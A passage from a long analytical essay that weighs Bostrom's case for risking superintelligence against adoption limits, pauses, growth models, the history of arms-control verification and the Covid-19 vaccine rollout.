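| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |

A launch that would benefit only one person in ten if it succeeded can apparently still justify a 77% risk of killing everyone, because the promised benefit is so large. Each person reached would gain another 1,360 years, so the average gain would be 136 years, more than three times what people have left now. If half of people gained only 20 years each, the average gain would be 10 years, which justifies much less risk.

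A defender can therefore always answer doubts about adoption by claiming a larger benefit. With a life expectancy of a million years and 10% adoption, the threshold would be above 99.9%. The size of the benefit therefore needs as much evidence as the number of people it would reach. The 1,400 years are an assumption about what medicine could achieve.

The threshold also depends on how much people care about distant years, and adoption matters much more when the far future doesn't dominate the sum. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life count for about 3% less for each year one has to wait for it. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Using these values in the go/no-go choice lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%, or to 7% if only a tenth of people benefit. If life after the launch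 is also twice as good, another of Bostrom's variations, the figures are 72% and 21%.

It matters less for the question of when to launch. In Bostrom's model of timing, safety research gradually reduces the risk while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if AI launches today, r is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a best wait of about nine years. If only a tenth of people benefit, average life expectancy after the launch is 176 years instead of 1,400, and the best wait grows to between eleven and twelve years.

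None of these averages shows who takes the risk and who benefits. If only 10% of people received the treatment, the other 90% would face a 77% chance of death and gain nothing. If they knew beforehand that they would never receive it, they would have no reason to accept any risk. This also affects Bostrom's argument that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. He reasons that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, but the poor gain only if somebody pays for their treatment. Bostrom recognises that the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but leaves that question outside the scope of his paper.

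In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom measures people's welfare and mostly ignores what they want. Many people care about future generations, and Häggström guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom says that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy, but Häggström finds this disclaimer too convenient.

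### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's patient would be foolish to accept dangerous surgery if a safer drug were likely to arrive in time. DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, asked how likely that is. Bostrom models progress in AI safety with four phases after the technology becomes available, eight scenarios and several discount rates. He also works out how a decision-maker should respond to a series of imperfect safety tests. But he gives no probability that biotechnology will greatly lengthen lives in the next few decades without superintelligence. DaystarEld concludes that Bostrom treats that probability as close to zero in the paper's main results.

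The paper does have a section on changes in the death rate, which DaystarEld answers in a follow-up comment. In that section, Bostrom says that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably. For example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in fifty years, when AI would be much safer. The treatments could come from ordinary medicine or from weaker AI, and they would affect the decision as soon as people could foresee them.

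Bostrom then tests an extreme case, in which the death rate falls to his 1,400-year level just as artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people) becomes possible. At a 3% discount rate, the best pause gets longer, but not dramatically, partly because most of the safety gains come early. At 1.5%, some pauses become much longer.

So DaystarEld is right that the probability is missing, but Bostrom did examine what such a breakthrough would change. He also argues that we shouldn't expect it soon, because new medicines must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach enough people to affect the world's death rate. This is a sensible point about adoption, and it should also apply to a superintelligence's medicines, but in the go/no-go model those work for everyone from the moment of launch.

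Correcting that inconsistency makes little difference to the threshold. If a superintelligence's treatments took ten years to reach people, and then reached everyone, the threshold would fall only from 97% to 96%. But a delay in ordinary medicine matters just as little. If there is a 10% chance that medicine will offer the same 1,400 years without superintelligence, twenty years from now, average life expectancy without a launch is about 122 years instead of 40, and the threshold for launching now falls to 91%. If the chance is 50%, the threshold is 68%. DaystarEld doesn't offer a probability either, so nobody in this exchange has shown which figure to use. Still, a defender who accepts the 1,400 years can't dismiss even a small chance of getting them more safely, because the benefit would be just as large without superintelligence.

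### Pauses as people would carry them out

Bostrom pays much closer attention to human failings when he discusses pauses in AI development. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to stop again when it mattered. Regulators might require useless paperwork, and research might move to less careful companies or countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, and countries that signed an agreement might cheat. Computers could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. A pause might also become permanent, or need a powerful enforcement agency that pushed the world towards totalitarianism.

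These are real possibilities, and anyone who proposes a pause should estimate how likely they are. But Bostrom attaches no probabilities to them, and he gives no similar list of ways people might fail to distribute a superintelligence's cures. He does mention some good side effects, such as more money for safety research as an alternative to pausing. He also says that a pause a leading developer takes alone would avoid many of the problems and would end automatically when a competitor caught up, but he thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead.

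That complicates his own advice, which is to move quickly until AGI is possible, then perhaps pause before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. So in some of his scenarios, it is worth hurrying through the earlier, slower period of safety research to reach the faster one.

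The plan works only if someone pauses when the prize is closest and rivals may be only months behind, so the pause might require mutual restraint. Bostrom imagines the United States and China temporarily suspending their largest training runs, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle. If people follow the first half of his advice but nobody manages the pause, they will have given up years of safety research without getting the faster progress that would have made up for them.

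In Bostrom's model, the decision-maker launches sooner when a system keeps passing safety tests and waits longer when it keeps failing them. Outside the model, he says, the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. For example, a test that detects a dangerous system 90% of the time prevents only 45% of dangerous launches if the company ignores half of the warnings. Bostrom recognises the adoption factor for safety tests but leaves it out of his 97% threshold.

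### Would a richer world take more care?

The willingness to cooperate might itself grow, and Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offers a reason to expect this. He models an economy that can use its workers and scientists to produce either consumption or safety. The safety goods include pollution control, precautions in laboratories and even treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. In the model, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is

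δ = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is total consumption, H is total safety and k is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety reduces it.

Suppose first that society always devotes the same share of its people to safety. Consumption and safety then grow at the same rate in the long run. If ε is greater than β, the risk keeps rising and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. For example, if ε exceeds β by 0.5 and the economy grows by 2% a year, the risk grows by about 1% a year and doubles in roughly seventy years.

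Aschenbrenner then lets society choose the share that suits it best. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. So they move workers and scientists into safety, and the risk can rise for a time and then fall towards zero. Carl Sagan and others have called the middle of that curve a "time of perils", when humanity can already destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth makes this period more dangerous but shorter, and on balance it can improve the chance of long-term survival. The result doesn't require people to care about distant generations, but it fails if risk grows too quickly with the size of the economy and research yields too little.

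*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. If AI makes the world much richer, governments might become more willing to pay for protection. Proponents of the necessity argument therefore have a respectable reason to expect better politics in a richer future.

According to a summary by Riley Harris, the philosopher David Thorstad considers this the best argument for a temporary time of perils but finds several weaknesses in it. Aschenbrenner's model makes consumption the source of risk, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from new technology. It is also unclear whether more work on safety would be enough to control them. And even if the model correctly describes what societies ought to do, real societies may do something else.

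*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), a later version of the model, deals with part of this. It makes risk depend directly on the level of technology and lets a single planner decide how much consumption to give up for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands Thorstad's criticism. In their simulation, which could represent a world that starts in 1949, the risk today is about 0.1% a year and begins to fall around 2049. Humanity's chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points.

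Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't assume unusually selfless motives, since their planner is as impatient as economists usually take people to be. They do assume perfect coordination, because a single planner has no rivals and can't leave the sacrifices to anyone else. They don't consider a case where ten equal countries each decide for themselves and count only their own tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, but their condition for when safety becomes worth a sacrifice can be used to make a rough estimate. The countries would begin making sacrifices about 75 years later than the planner, when the yearly risk was more than four times as high.

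Other writers make the same exception for coordination. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates Aschenbrenner's result as holding unless something like a lack of coordination prevents it. In an online discussion of his first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a reader pointed out that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are, and wealth may even pay for more of it.

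Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede much of this. They say that their conclusion about policy assumes that policy is optimal, and that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn it. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival can fall to zero. They also find that the effect of acceleration is ambiguous when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, which may be the better description of AI. In the abstract of the latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high, so growth could still be too fast.

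Thorstad's doubt about real societies therefore still stands, and settling it would take evidence about how governments behave as they grow richer. Suppose growth does make them more cooperative, so that the probability of high willingness in the earlier example doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The probability of adoption after a political failure then rises from 0.39 to about 0.53, which helps the defender of AI. But the political route's chance of success also rises, from about 0.22 to 0.38, which makes AI less necessary.

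## Arms control: what better verification changed

Distrust can keep two rivals building weapons that both would rather give up, as in Brennan and Buchanan's game. If AI made cheating easy to catch, some agreements that now look hopeless might become possible. Negotiators have already tried using seismometers and satellites to catch cheating, so there is historical evidence on whether better detection helps.

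Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. To deter cheating, it has to detect a violation and identify the government responsible early enough for the others to respond, and they have to be willing to do so. Suppose a government that cheats loses five times what it gains if the others punish it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds 20%. If the others have a 50% chance of detecting the violation, an 80% chance of then agreeing on who did it and a 30% chance of then acting in time, the chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12%. Raising detection to 95% brings it to about 23%, which is enough to deter cheating. But if the others have only a 20% chance of acting, even perfect detection brings it to 16%, below the 20% needed.

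These numbers are invented, but they show how the same detector could rescue one agreement and make no difference to another.

### The test ban of 1963

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The talks stalled over inspections. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but an underground test shakes the ground much like a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three inspections a year would be enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an outline of the American government's papers on the talks. The American negotiator Arthur Dean said he had suggested eight to ten in informal conversations without an interpreter, but the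 Soviet side believed he had offered two to four.

In September 1962 Soviet and American scientists approved the idea of "black boxes", automatic stations that would record tremors without an inspector, and thought they had a compromise. Khrushchev was encouraged, but he had only two or three stations in mind, and Kennedy answered that his own scientists wanted many more. Kennedy's science adviser also warned that the boxes wouldn't replace inspections, because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes.

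In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). They took only 12 days to agree on a ban covering the atmosphere, space and the sea. The US Senate approved this Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19.

So detection at a distance made the treaty possible because no country had to admit foreign inspectors, but it doesn't explain why the treaty came in 1963. The United States and Britain had called for an atmospheric ban in September 1961 and had written a draft covering all three environments by August 1962. Soviet negotiators accepted that draft the following July with two changes. The Office of the Historian mentions no improvement in instruments between those dates, but it does mention the Cuban missile crisis, after which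 Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote of renewed efforts on arms control. The Nuclear Museum also cites public fear of fallout and a shared wish to slow the arms race.

Poor detection of underground tests created a demand for inspections, but distrust and the intrusiveness of the inspections made them unacceptable. An AI system able to tell Soviet earthquakes from Soviet bombs might have saved the full ban, but both sides also had an interest in more tests. A Soviet delegate had argued in 1961 that his country couldn't let the Americans keep their lead in weapons, and American officials began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, the month of the signing. Underground testing increased after the treaty, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

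### Satellites and missile silos

The 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, are the best example of technology making it possible to verify arms control without inspectors. Neither superpower would allow inspections on its soil, and Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into other ways of checking an agreement. The treaties relied on "national technical means", which in practice meant mainly spy satellites, as The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains.

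Even this method needed some cooperation. In the text that the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, each side promises not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things to defeat it. The two governments also used a joint commission to discuss compliance questions. But the agreement on offensive weapons had no mechanism for dealing with a violation, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, so each side could only complain or stop complying itself.

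Satellites could be used to count missile silos but showed very little of what was inside them, so the 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Satellites had removed the need for intrusive inspections only for the part of the arsenal visible from space, and both countries kept competing by adding warheads to their missiles.

As with the test ban, the instruments were ready years before politicians were willing to agree. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. By 1972 the United States also believed it had about as many warheads as it could need, so it was prepared to accept some form of parity. Good detection was probably necessary for the agreement, but for more than a decade it hadn't been enough.

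The history of the follow-up treaty, SALT II, supports this. The US Senate never ratified it after the Soviet Union occupied Afghanistan in 1979. Satellite monitoring worked as well as before, but relations between the superpowers had collapsed. Yet the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* reports that both sides formally observed the treaty's main limits until 1986. The political route had failed by the usual measure, because the treaty was not in force, but it still produced much of the restraint the treaty was meant to secure.

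Better measurement contributed more to a less famous treaty, the superpowers' 1974 agreement to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. During the Reagan administration the treaty was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recalls in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Estimating a bomb's size from the tremor alone is difficult because the strength of the signal depends on the surrounding rock. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions at close range, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Here the obstacle was detection, made worse by distrust, and measurement helped remove it. But the scientists could take those measurements only because Moscow and Washington had already become friendly enough to invite them.

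New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, which would have astonished the negotiators of 1963. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits in the meantime. He wanted an agreement that included China.

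China objects to limits mainly because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, so even a perfect count of warheads would do little to address its objection. It has over 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each, and it says that they should make substantial cuts before asking it to accept limits (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). When the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

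### A working network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans the underground tests that the 1963 treaty did not ban. The monitoring network has grown enormously since 1996, but the treaty has still not entered into force, which makes it close to an experiment on whether better detection brings agreement.

The organisation preparing for the treaty, the CTBTO, runs stations that monitor the ground, the sea and the air for explosions, or sample the air for radioactive traces. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of a planned 321 stations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, the only tests any country has declared this century.

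But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. By February 2026, 178 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 had not. The United States, Russia, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't. The nine still hadn't ratified it at the end of August, when the UN's disarmament chief warned that any new test could provoke others, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported.

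The missing states have different reasons. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents raised one objection about detection, that other countries could hide small tests, and another about national interest, that the United States might one day need to test to keep its own weapons reliable. The network has since become far better at detecting tests, and the Senate hasn't voted again.

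Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that Russia promised at the time not to test unless the United States did. The withdrawal was not a response to any flaw in the seismometers used to detect tests. North Korea shows more clearly that reliable detection doesn't always deter a country, since it tested six times although the world was certain to notice.

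An accusation against China shows that detecting an event is different from knowing what it was. In February 2026 an American official said that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and had used "decoupling" to hide it. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) explains that this means setting off the bomb in a large cavern, which muffles the tremor. China replied that it was keeping its testing moratorium. The CTBTO (2026) said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, and that its network could pick up explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The previous October, the CTBTO (2025) had claimed that the network would detect "any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". The test-ban treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small, so a government can break it without the network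 being able to prove it.

Eleven days later the CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart, too weak for anyone to establish their cause from that data alone. Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, thought there was very little chance that the signal was anything but a single explosion. Satellite pictures of the test site were inconclusive, according to *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест*, a Bulgarian news report by Vesti.bg on Yeaw's remarks. Although the signal was ambiguous, Yeaw used it to argue for American testing, saying that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if its rivals could run tests it couldn't detect.

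The treaty includes a way to investigate such a dispute, including site inspections, but nobody can use it until the treaty enters into force. That depends partly on the United States and China.

The network also relies on political support. Its 2025 budget was about $139 million, and by the end of that year states had paid 84% of the dollar contributions they owed, down from 95% a year earlier. Sharing data from national stations is "entirely voluntary", according to a statement quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website. The website also reports that the United States has accused China of frequently blocking data from its stations, and that China has denied this.

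Dismissing the network because of these limits would repeat Schmidt's mistake of giving a policy no credit unless it fully succeeds. The nuclear powers carried out more than 2,000 tests in the twentieth century, and only North Korea has declared any since. The CTBTO, which is not a neutral judge, credits the treaty and its network with helping to create a norm against testing. Simulations have also made tests less useful to countries with advanced weapons. Still, a government that wants to test must expect others to notice anything but a small or well-muffled explosion, which may be part of why so few have tried.

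### The inspections Washington rejected

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but gives nobody the job of checking that members comply. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

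American officials argued that the visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would expose companies' trade secrets and research on defences. Fixing either problem by ordinary means made the other worse. A vaccine factory can use much of the same equipment to make a weapon, so a limited inspection reveals little, and one thorough enough to rule out weapons work may also reveal how the company makes its products. A lack of interest may have mattered too. The United States didn't come back with a stronger protocol, and it opposed verification for more than two decades afterwards.

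This case leaves more room for a technical remedy than the others, because a method that revealed weapons without revealing secrets would resolve both complaints.

### What famous cases can show

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty shows that good detection doesn't always produce agreement, and the 150-kiloton treaty suggests that it sometimes helps a great deal. But famous cases like these are a poor sample, so they can't show how often detection helps. If governments never start talks because checking would be hopeless, there is no treaty to remember, and the famous cases will understate the importance of detection. They will overstate it if rivals who could easily watch each other often don't bother to negotiate.

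A fairer test would list every kind of weapon that became much easier to monitor, whether or not anyone proposed a treaty, and compare their outcomes with those of weapons that stayed hard to monitor. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of better detection from the effects of other changes. The 1963 treaty followed a crisis that had frightened both leaders, and the 1988 joint measurements came as the Cold War was ending.

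### What AI could add

Verification is an awkward example for the necessity argument. A detector reduces the danger only by helping governments sign and enforce an agreement, so anyone who counts it among AI's benefits is relying on a political solution and can't also claim that governments will never restrain themselves. Better analysis of seismic records also doesn't require a superintelligence, so it can't justify much of the risk of building one.

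AI may nevertheless make the political route more promising. Its contribution depends on what a verified agreement needs from states:

| Need | Nuclear tests | Biological weapons | Training of advanced AI | Could AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Visits to suspicious sites | Visits to laboratories and factories | Visits to data centres, or checks on their chips | No, but it could reduce the number of visits or what inspectors learn from them |
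| Data | Records from nearby stations | DNA orders, equipment purchases, air and water samples | Electricity use, chip numbers, training records | It could analyse the data, but states would have to release whatever isn't public |
| Shared trust in the tool | Agreement on what counts as a bomb | Agreement on what counts as suspicious research | Confidence that a rival hasn't tampered with the tool | Only in part, through tests that all sides can repeat |
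| Response | Inspections, then penalties | Inspections, then penalties | A halt to the training, or penalties | No |

Researchers are already working on the weakness in nuclear test detection that the Chinese case exposed. In September 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to learn how to detect small tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as an imitation of a decoupled test. Monitoring can improve through such experiments without advanced AI, though a machine-learning system could also train on recordings from them.

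The usefulness of such a system would depend on its false alarm rate. Suppose there are 10,000 small natural tremors a year near places where someone might test, and one bomb test. A system that detects the test but wrongly flags 1% of the tremors raises about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, there are about ten false alarms and one real one. If every alarm required an inspection, no government would accept the hundred or so a year that the first system would produce, but eleven is close to the eight to ten that Dean suggested in 1962. By reducing false alarms, AI could make an agreement less intrusive, and intrusiveness was a large part of the problem in 1963.

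AI would do less about distrust. If an American AI had sided with Yeaw about the 2020 tremors, China would have no more reason to agree than it does now. A system that both countries had built and tested together might be more convincing. Scientists did something similar when they approved the black boxes in 1962, but their governments still couldn't agree on how many to install.

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advises the convention's members to spend less time on the proposal's details and use the political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found little substance in the part of the speech about biological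 weapons, which lasted less than two minutes. Both reactions make sense. After twenty years of American opposition to verification, a president who says he wants it has removed one political obstacle, even if the AI system never works.

*The Invisible Inspectors*, an enthusiastic account of the idea in the partisan newsletter Malone News, lists what such a system might analyse. Some of it is public, such as scientific papers, patents and published gene sequences, and AI could search it without permission. The rest includes orders for synthetic DNA, equipment purchases, financial records and readings from sensors that sample air and water. Governments would have to collect much of this from companies and hand it over, and a state with a secret weapons programme has a strong incentive to withhold anything that would reveal it.

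The newsletter demonstrates the method by investigating the origins of Covid-19, focusing on a laboratory in Wuhan. This example is a poor way to win China's trust in the tool, and it shows how easily people searching for suspicious patterns can direct the search at what they already suspect.

Some critics doubt that states would accept an international agreement against using AI to make biological weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls such proposals "disconnected from reality". If he is right, an AI verification system would probably meet the same resistance, because it would need data from the same governments.

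Agreements on AI itself would need verification too. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, but that is not a limit anyone could check. The easiest limit to verify would be the one Bostrom imagines, in which the largest data centres stand idle for a time. They use so much electricity and give off so much heat that outsiders have a fair chance of noticing whether one is running. But outsiders can learn little about what is inside one, as with a missile silo in 1972. To verify an agreement that let companies serve their customers but banned them from training a superintelligence, someone would have to check what the chips were doing.

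AI might allow a new kind of inspection. An AI inspector could read a company's training records on a sealed computer, report only whether the company had kept to the limit, and then be erased along with everything it had read, whereas a human inspector would remember the records. If that worked, it would address Khrushchev's complaint about spying, and perhaps the complaint about trade secrets that helped defeat the biological weapons protocol.

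The data centre's owner would still have to let the AI inspector in and give it genuine records. Both sides would also have to believe that nobody had tampered with the inspector, even though the companies under inspection might be the ones best able to build it. Governments that had agreed to a limit because they didn't trust advanced AI would be relying on an AI to enforce that limit.

Governments would also need to decide beforehand how to respond to a violation. If a company could finish a forbidden system within weeks, faster detection would help only if other governments were ready to act at once. A body like the joint commission of 1972, which could discuss a suspected violation but not punish it, would probably be too slow.

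## Vaccines and other defences: from invention to use

A vaccine needs less agreement between governments than an arms treaty does, so vaccines should be a favourable case for the technical route. The Covid-19 vaccines also left a detailed record of how long each step took and who had to act.

### From genetic sequence to injection

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine uses mRNA, a molecule that makes the body's cells produce one of the virus's proteins. Its designers could start work as soon as they had the virus's genetic sequence. According to Pipeline Review's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*, the sequence was released on 11 January 2020 and the design was finished two days later. Moderna completed a first batch within four weeks, and the first volunteer received a dose in March. The large trial needed to show whether the vaccine worked began on 27 July, according to *SARS-CoV-2*,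 a review of research on the virus.

The table follows Moderna's vaccine as far as that trial, and Covid-19 vaccines in general after it.

| Step | Date | What its speed depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities share the sequence | 11 January 2020 | A government's decision |
| Scientists finish the design | 13 January 2020 | Science |
| First batch for trials is ready | 7 February 2020 | Science and outside funding |
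| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March 2020 | Science and safety rules |
| Governments begin placing large orders | Mid-2020 | Governments |
| Large trial begins | 27 July 2020 | Earlier results, money and volunteers |
| Britain approves a vaccine and gives the first injection outside a trial | 2 and 8 December 2020 | Trial results and a regulator |
| India suspends exports | March 2021 | A government's decision |
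| The international sharing scheme has shipped 38% of the doses planned for the year | 26 November 2021 | Money, factories and exports |
| About 45% of the world's people have had two doses | 8 December 2021 | Supply, delivery and public acceptance |

The first injection, of a similar vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech, came 332 days after the release of the sequence. American regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine ten days later. Design took two of the 332 days, so a faster design tool could have saved two days at most.

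Scientists could design a Covid vaccine in two days because they had already studied related coronaviruses and knew which protein to copy and how to hold it in the right shape. They don't have this knowledge for every virus. There is still no HIV vaccine after four decades of research, and an AI that found one would save far more than two days. The Covid timeline is therefore weak evidence about what AI could do against a virus that scientists don't understand.

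Trials are harder to shorten. A company learns whether its vaccine prevents a disease only when enough unvaccinated volunteers have fallen ill. A better design tool might have produced a candidate more likely to pass, but the company would still have had to wait for the result.

*Identifying priority challenges and solutions for COVID-19 vaccine delivery* credits the record speed of vaccine development to new methods such as mRNA and to governments that invested before they knew which vaccines would work. A defender of AI can reasonably expect frightened governments to take that risk again, but this is optimism about politics as well as technology.

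### Where the doses went

By mid-2021, regulators had authorised six vaccines for emergency use and almost 300 more candidates were in development, according to *COVID-19 Vaccine Collaborative Supply Planning*. The countries that made vaccines served their own people first and restricted exports. Rich countries without vaccine factories could sign contracts directly with manufacturers. Most poor countries relied on COVAX, an international scheme that pooled money to buy vaccines and share them out.

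*The 100 Days Mission*, a report on a 2022 pandemic preparedness summit, explains that COVAX lacked the money to order enough doses early. COVAX was also counting on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, to make 100 million doses a month. A fire in January 2021 held production to about 60 million, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*, and India then suspended exports to deal with its own outbreak. By 26 November, COVAX had shipped 537 million doses, against a goal of 1.425 billion by the end of the year (*International Efforts and Next Steps to Advance COVID-19 Vaccines Research and Production*).

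An AI that got more doses out of each factory, or found a substitute for a scarce ingredient, would have eased the shortage in early 2021. But by September manufacturers were producing nearly 1.5 billion doses a month, while health workers were giving about 30 million a day, or 900 million a month. *Towards a new model of global health justice*, which reports these figures, adds that access remained starkly unequal. *What vaccine inequity has taught us* says that rich countries hoarded doses, and that donating them proved more complicated than expected.

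### What the vaccines achieved, and what the shortfall cost

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, used a model to estimate how many deaths the vaccines prevented between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. For each of 185 countries and territories, they worked out how fast the virus must have been spreading to produce the deaths that occurred. They then simulated the epidemic again with the same underlying rate of spread but no vaccines, and counted the additional deaths.

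Vaccines prevented an estimated 14.4 million deaths, based on officially reported Covid deaths. Many countries miss a large share of deaths, so a second estimate used excess mortality, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number. The second estimate was 19.8 million deaths prevented, or 63% of the 31.4 million that would otherwise have occurred.

Watson and colleagues also asked what would have happened if countries had met two international targets for the end of 2021. COVAX aimed for the poorer countries it served to fully vaccinate 20% of their people, and the World Health Organization (WHO) aimed for every country to reach 40%.

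| | Deaths prevented by vaccines in 2021 | Further deaths prevented at 20% | Further deaths prevented at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 19.8 million | 156,900 | 599,300 |
| Low-income countries | 180,300 | 81,750 | 200,000 |

The vaccines did a great deal of good despite uneven adoption, because a vaccine's benefit grows with each person who takes it. Worldwide, meeting the 40% target would have increased the number of deaths prevented by only 3%. But the target was modest, since rich countries had vaccinated 69% of their people by then. Low-income countries had vaccinated under 4% of theirs, and meeting the target there would have more than doubled the number of deaths prevented.

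These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. A country without them would probably have kept its restrictions for longer, so fewer people would have died than the model predicts. Longer restrictions would also have meant more lost schooling and income, which the model doesn't include. The 95% range of 19.1 to 20.4 million doesn't reflect this uncertainty. The estimates for poor countries are weaker still, because many of them have no complete record of deaths. In low-income countries, vaccines prevented an estimated 20,000 or so deaths based on reported deaths, but about nine times as many based on excess mortality.

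By the same figures, the vaccines prevented an average of about 54,000 deaths a day in that first year. If an AI had saved the two days spent on design, and every later step had also come two days earlier, the vaccines might have prevented very roughly 100,000 more deaths, about two-thirds as many as meeting the COVAX target would have prevented. Much larger time savings would have to come from trials, approval and manufacturing.

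### Who accepted the vaccine

By the summer of 2021 any American adult could get a free COVID-19 vaccine, so supply was no longer the obstacle to vaccination in the United States. But counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2020 had substantially lower vaccination rates than those that voted for Joe Biden, according to *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States*.

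*Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* compared US states from January 2020 to July 2022 and examined whether stronger health systems led to more vaccination. Among states that had voted for Biden, those with more doctors and health workers and fewer uninsured people vaccinated more of their population. The study found no such connection among states that had voted for Trump. The governor's party mattered less than how the state's residents voted. Five of the ten states with the lowest adjusted death rates had Republican governors, but states with more Trump voters had more infections and deaths on average.

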